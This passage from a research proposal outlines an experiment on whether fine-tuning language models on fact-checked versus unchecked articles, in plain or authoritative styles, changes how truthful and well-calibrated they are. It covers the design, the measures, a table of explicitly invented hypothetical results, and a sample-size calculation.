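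All four versions contain a full date and a source. Precise detail and citations are part of an authoritative style, but removing them would also remove claims, so the comparison has to keep them and the length fixed and vary the style only through wording. Real checkers often cut a claim or add an attribution. The main experiment should therefore only replace each false claim with a true one, and a second experiment could test cuts and attributions.

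The researchers would then test the base model on each claim before training, as Becker and colleagues did, and build separate training sets from familiar and unfamiliar material. They would sort both versions of an article by whether the model gave the true fact when tested, which makes eight training sets in all. They would need to train several copies of the model on each set, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

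Ordinary journalism may contain too few errors for the comparison to work. If only about 2% of the claims in a draft are false, the checked and unchecked sets are nearly identical. The researchers could choose drafts in which the checkers found many mistakes, or add more errors of the same kinds to raise the error rate to, say, 10% and 25%. Drafts with only natural errors should remain a separate condition, since added errors may have different effects.

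The main tests should cover subjects that are absent from the training articles. They would measure:

- supported and unsupported claims in long answers, with refusals and length reported
- right, wrong and declined short answers, with and without an instruction to guess, and at several stated thresholds
- how well stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones
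- lies, honest answers and evasions on MASK
- assertiveness of wording, and how often readers accept wrong answers

No single measure would be enough, since even a model that is always wrong can be perfectly calibrated.

The hypotheses predict different patterns. The numbers below are invented false claims per hundred on new subjects, for answers of the same length.

| What fine-tuning teaches | Unchecked, plain | Unchecked, authoritative | Checked, plain | Checked, authoritative |
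|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, from checked text | 40 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Only style | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| To write like a reliable source, recognised by style | 40 | 34 | 40 | 34 |

In the first row, fact-checking reduces errors in both styles. In the second, neither fact-checking nor style reduces errors, but readers are likely to accept more of the wrong answers from models trained on authoritative text. The third row follows from the persona hypothesis. If a model identifies reliable writers by their tone, authoritative text could make it more truthful even when nobody has checked that text. Without plain versions for comparison, researchers could mistake this for an effect of fact-checking.

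The split by familiarity also tests whether errors come from training a model on claims it didn't already know. If models trained on unfamiliar claims make more errors than those trained on familiar ones, and checking makes little difference in either group, then choosing claims the model already knows matters more than verifying them. If checking helps only with familiar claims, developers need to choose familiar claims and verify them.

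The effect could be small, so a test would need many claims to detect it. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 38 false claims per hundred, it would need about 9,400 independent claims from each of the two models compared. The real number would be higher because claims in the same answer are not independent. A model that confuses two people, for example, gets many details wrong.

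A developer that already pays experts to correct drafts could run a smaller version of this test now, because it has the drafts and the corrected texts. It would need to rewrite both sets in the same style and at the same length, train a few copies of a model on each, and have people check the answers without knowing which texts each copy was trained on.
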